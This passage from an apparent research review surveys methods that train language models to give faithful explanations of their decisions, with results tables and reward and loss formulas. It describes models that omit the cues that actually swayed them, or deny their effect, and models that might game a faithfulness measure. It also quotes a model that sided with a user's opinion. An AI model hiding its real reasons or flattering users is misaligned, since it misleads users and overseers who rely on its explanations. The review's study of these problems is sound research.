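| Inference between sentences (SNLI) | 17.7% → 29.9% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 24.3% → 19.2% |
| News topics (AG News) | 18.5% → 28.1% | 14.9% → 26.5% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Across both models, the rate rose in 15 of 18 cases. Training on the correct labels instead left the rate about the same or lowered it. The rates look low partly because each explanation could involve only one word, and often no single word reverses a label. Even the constructed word lists for tweets passed only 30.4% of the time with the larger model.

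Some of the improvement carried over to types of explanation the model wasn't trained on. After training on word lists for tweets, the larger model also wrote better redactions and edits of tweets. Improvements carried over less well to other tasks. Training on word lists for tweets raised the pass rate for word lists by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 points on AG News, but models trained on redactions or edits did poorly on new tasks.

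Training also changed the models' decisions. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy, but in their results, training on word lists lowered the larger model's accuracy from 81.5% to 59.7% on AG News and from 81.4% to 65.3% on SNLI. A model whose labels have become easier to reverse will pass the check more often, even if its explanations have not improved. To find out how much of the improvement this accounts for, one could redact random words and compare how often the label changes before and after training.

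The AG News edits are better evidence that the explanations themselves improved, because their pass rate rose from 4.9% to 41.7% while the model's accuracy barely changed (81.5% before training and 81.8% after).

### Rewarding the mention of influential words

Cheah and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an inserted word that changed the answer, or left out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

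One of their examples asks why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the options are (A) to be helpful and (B) to take credit. Suppose the model answers (A), but switches to (B) if Jordan "secretly" stayed late. A training step then works as follows:

1. Give the model the question with "secretly" in it and its answer (B), and ask for 16 explanations.
2. Search each explanation for the word. Suppose 4 mention it and 12 don't.
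3. Give the 4 a reward of 1, because "secretly" changed the answer, and the 12 a reward of 0.
4. Subtract the average reward, 0.25, and divide by the standard deviation, 0.43. The 4 explanations now score +1.73 and the other 12 score −0.58.
5. Adjust the model's weights to make the first kind of explanation more probable and the second kind less probable.

If "secretly" had not changed the answer, the 12 explanations that left it out would have received the reward.

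After training, phi-CCT (the correlation between influence and mention) for inserted words rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. The paper also reports scores of 0.664 and 0.607 for models trained on inserted opinions, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is (A). These two figures are less certain because the paper gives the same pair for a different experiment.

In that other experiment, the models learned to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. They became much better at this, but they still left the insertions they could detect out of their written explanations, and often wrote that the word had no effect. A model can therefore have usable information about what influenced its decision and leave that information out of its explanation unless training rewards including it.

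The improvement from reinforcement learning carried over to new datasets, but mostly not to new kinds of insertion. Llama scored 0.178 on inserted opinions after training only on inserted words, but training it on opinions didn't help with words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

This method is meant to change the model's explanations without changing its answers. The answer is already in the prompt when the model writes its explanation, and training adjusts only the explanation's text. But the same weights produce the answers, so the answers can change too. The researchers recorded which insertions changed the answer only once, before training. If the trained model no longer switches to (B) when it reads "secretly", the reward will still favour explanations that cite the word, which teaches the model to give a false reason.

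Cheah and colleagues acknowledge this problem but didn't measure how far the answers had drifted or whether accuracy had changed. Their paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores compare the explanations with the trained model's decisions or the original model's. If they used the original model's decisions, a high score would show only that the new explanations fit the old decisions.

One solution would be to use the original model for all predictions and the trained copy only to explain them. The recorded decisions would then stay correct. This works only for explanations written after the answer.

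### Rewarding reasoning that helps an observer

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that lets an observer predict the models' other answers. In most of their experiments, they took a question with two possible answers and added a cue, such as the claim that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. The observer, another language model, read this question with the model's reasoning and answer, then predicted what the model would answer without the cue.

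When the observer was wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrote the reasoning to state openly that the cue had influenced the answer. It had up to ten attempts to produce a version that led the observer to the right prediction. Training then minimised this loss (leaving out a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite):

loss = −R log p(successful reasoning) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(misleading reasoning))

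The first term makes the successful version more probable, and the second makes the misleading one less probable. R, the example's weight, is 5 when reading the reasoning changed the observer's prediction from wrong to right or the reverse.

A user asked gpt-oss-120b whether it was morally unacceptable to eat the last doughnut, which a husband had been saving, and added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, the model answered no and explained that the offence was minor. After training, it wrote that such behaviour is typically judged unacceptable, but that "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and again answered no. The new explanation is a worse argument for the answer, but the user learns much more from it about why the model gave that answer.

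Before training, the observer recognised 12% of the SNLI cases where a cue changed the answer. After training, it recognised 87% and raised a false alarm in fewer than 3% of the other cases. Suppose cues change 300 of 1,000 answers and the false-alarm rate is 3% both before and after training. Before training, 28% of the answers that the observer judged free of influence would have been influenced (264 of 943). After training, the figure would be 5% (39 of 718).

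Hase and Potts combine the two error rates into one score, the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers the observer catches and the share of other answers it correctly clears. An observer that never suspects influence scores 0. They trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on general exam questions and found that the improvement carried over to other subjects:

| Questions | Before training | After training |
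|---|---|---|
| General exams (MMLU, used in training) | 0.510 | 0.791 |
| School science (ARC) | 0.547 | 0.898 |
| Everyday ethics | 0.358 | 0.636 |
| Medical exams | 0.247 | 0.718 |

Instructions alone were less effective than training. The best prompt for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters described the test in detail and raised the score by 11 points, while training raised it by 36. Rewriting also worked better than reinforcement learning with the same reward. On cues it hadn't seen in training, gpt-oss-120b scored 81% with rewriting and about 67% with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning lengthened the reasoning from an average of 137 words to 187, while rewriting kept it about the same length, at 133.

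In these experiments, the explanations seem to have changed to fit the decisions. After training, an observer who saw only the answers was no better at predicting the model, and the larger models followed cues about as often as before. Keeping the decisions stable took some care, because the weight R rewards being influenced by a cue as well as admitting it. Reasoning can correct a wrong prediction only if the answer surprised the observer, which usually means the model followed the cue. Hase and Potts found that weights above 5 could make models follow cues more often. To keep answers to questions without cues stable, they also trained on the models' original answers to those questions. Accuracy usually fell by only one or two points.

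The results were much weaker when the related question could differ from the original in any way, for instance by asking about "least" instead of "most". The observer's accuracy rose by about two points at most. On two of the four main datasets, an observer who saw only the answers also improved, so the gain there came from more predictable answers rather than more informative reasoning. A further experiment suggests a reason for the weaker results. When the researchers put the cue in the related question instead of the original one, the model had to explain in advance how it would react to a cue it hadn't seen, and could only guess which one to discuss. Training may work best when the model can tell which part of the input needs explaining.

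### Guiding the explanation with highlights

A highlight can supply the information that a free-text explanation leaves out. In *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) developed a system called G-TEx to do this. They first trained a model to predict labels and used its attention weights to find the most important words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases. They then linked these in a graph, added a layer to the model that passes information along the links, and trained the new model to write both a label and an explanation.

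They applied the test of Atanasova and colleagues, which looks for inserted words that change the label but don't appear in the explanation. These are the shares of inputs on which a T5 model failed:

| Highlights | e-SNLI (lower is better) | ComVE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 69.0% |
| Words | 11.1% | 57.5% |
| Pairs of words | 11.0% | 76.9% |
| Pairs of phrases | 10.1% | 76.4% |

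Pairs linking the two parts of the input improved explanations on e-SNLI, where the model compares two sentences, but made them worse on ComVE. Yuan and colleagues put ComVE's instruction in the first part of every input, so links between the parts carried little information. On e-SNLI, listing the important words at the end of the input reduced failures to 14.7%, so the graph gave some benefit beyond the highlighted words.

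The explanations also became slightly more similar to those written by people, and the labels were about as accurate as before or better. So G-TEx improved this measure of faithfulness without obviously making the explanations less plausible. Human evaluators found less redundant text, which is some evidence that the model wasn't passing the test by copying its input, but phi-CCT would check this better.

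It is also unclear whether the explanation changed to fit the decision or the decision changed to fit the highlights. The highlights describe the first model, but the second model generates the explanations. The second model also uses the graph to predict the label, so showing it "excellent" as an important word may lead it to rely on that word. The explanation would then be reasonable for the second model, but not for the model that supplied the highlights.

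*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) introduced CLUE, which avoids this problem by guiding the explanation without retraining the model. CLUE finds phrases in a claim and its evidence that agree or conflict, lists them in the prompt, and can also steer the model's attention towards them while it writes. For a Qwen model on one dataset, this raised the measured correlation from about −0.08 (slightly misleading) with an ordinary prompt to 0.10 (slightly informative). Sun reports that CLUE trades off faithfulness and plausibility, and that the benefits of both systems depend on the model and the task.

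### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

Other methods deliberately change how the model decides. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) introduced FRODO, which divides the work between two modules. The first learns to prefer correct reasoning to flawed reasoning, with this loss:

loss = −log σ(f(correct reasoning) − f(flawed reasoning))

Here f is the score the module gives to a piece of reasoning, and σ is the logistic function, so the loss falls as the correct version's score rises relative to the other's. The second module learns to base its answer on the reasoning it receives. As Cheah and colleagues object, correct reasoning needn't be the model's own, so faithfulness depends on whether the second module actually follows it.

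Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, automated the production of training data. (An earlier version of their method was called FRIT.) They replaced one step of a chain of thought with an irrelevant statement from a collection of about 350,000 facts and equations, let the model continue from there, and measured the effect on its original answer:

score = log p(answer | original reasoning) − log p(answer | disrupted reasoning)

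A score of 0.7 means the disruption made the answer about half as probable. The researchers kept continuations that scored between 0.5 and 8, since those below that range had usually ignored or corrected the disruption and those above it were usually incoherent. They then trained the model on the text that followed the irrelevant statement, giving more weight to continuations with higher scores.

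A model trained only in this way becomes easy to derail. To protect accuracy, Swaroop and colleagues added the correct answer to the end of many training examples. The two parts of the training pull against each other, because the added answer teaches the model to be right in spite of the disrupted reasoning before it. These results for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on school maths problems show the trade-off:

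| Training | Average score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.58 | 90% |
| LIFT, full weight on correct answers | 1.33 | 87% |
| LIFT, half weight | 1.81 | 82% |
| LIFT, no weight | 3.14 | 39% |

With the full weight, scores rose for all three models on all three datasets. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but a Mistral model's accuracy on the same maths problems fell from 50% to 41%, and the stated margins of error don't overlap. The comparison may also overstate LIFT's benefit, because the other models had trained on questions paired with final answers and no reasoning. That training could itself have taught them to answer without using the reasoning they write.

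One example question is whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore at a funeral, given that happy hardcore is dance music and that funerals are sombre and don't usually involve dancing. Before training, replacing any step of a Qwen model's reasoning had no measurable effect on its answer, but after training, replacing a step made the right answer about 20 times less probable.

A user may welcome this change, because correcting a mistake in the reasoning is now more likely to correct the answer. The trained model is more causally faithful, but it is also more vulnerable to its own errors. The question already contained everything the model needed, so ignoring an irrelevant sentence was sensible. The trained model's reasoning describes how the new model decides, so it can't be used to audit the old one. LIFT also only encourages the answer to depend on the reasoning, while some of the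 systems discussed earlier enforce this by design.

### Does the model learn to explain itself or to pass the test?

A model rewarded for scoring well on a measure may learn any behavior that raises its score. Cheah and colleagues' models could most simply have done this by mentioning every insertion, or none. The researchers prevented this by choosing training data in which exactly half of the insertions had changed the answer, so either strategy would earn the reward only half the time. They also found no sign that the models copied more of the question when they correctly mentioned a word. The explanations became shorter, especially when they mentioned no insertion. Shorter explanations are less likely to name an irrelevant word by accident, but they may also omit context that a user needs.

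Doi and colleagues checked whether their model had learned to name the same words regardless of the text. It chose words such as "hate" and "not" in tweets, and "Iraq" and "Google" in news. This rules out a fixed list of words, but a person who had never used the model would probably choose similar ones.

A trained model might just mention whatever would sway a sensible reader, which is harder to rule out. One could test for this by training a different model on the same records and checking whether it predicts the influential words equally well. Binder and colleagues used this kind of control for simpler facts about a model's behaviour.

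Swaroop and colleagues tested LIFT with two measures they hadn't used in training. One replaces a reasoning step but keeps the later steps unchanged, and the other deletes a step and everything after it. Scores on both improved for every model and dataset. This is useful evidence, especially since Sun and colleagues found that training on one test of reasoning doesn't reliably improve results on others. But these two measures and the one used in training all reward a model for changing its answer when its reasoning changes, so they can't distinguish a model that follows its reasoning from one that is easier to confuse. The LIFT researchers warn that a model trained this way could appear more faithful than it is, and they recommend independent checks when safety is at stake.

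Hase and Potts found that training helped much less with cues that count against an answer, such as a hidden comment marking an option as incorrect, than with cues that favour one. Both kinds changed a Qwen model's answers about equally often (18% of the time for cues against, 22% for cues in favour). Training on cues in favour raised the score from 34% to 72%, but training on cues against raised it only from 53% to 57%, even though the model learned its training examples perfectly. A user who had often seen a model admit to following a cue might reasonably assume that no cue had mattered when the model mentioned none, but for cues that count against an answer, that assumption would often be wrong.
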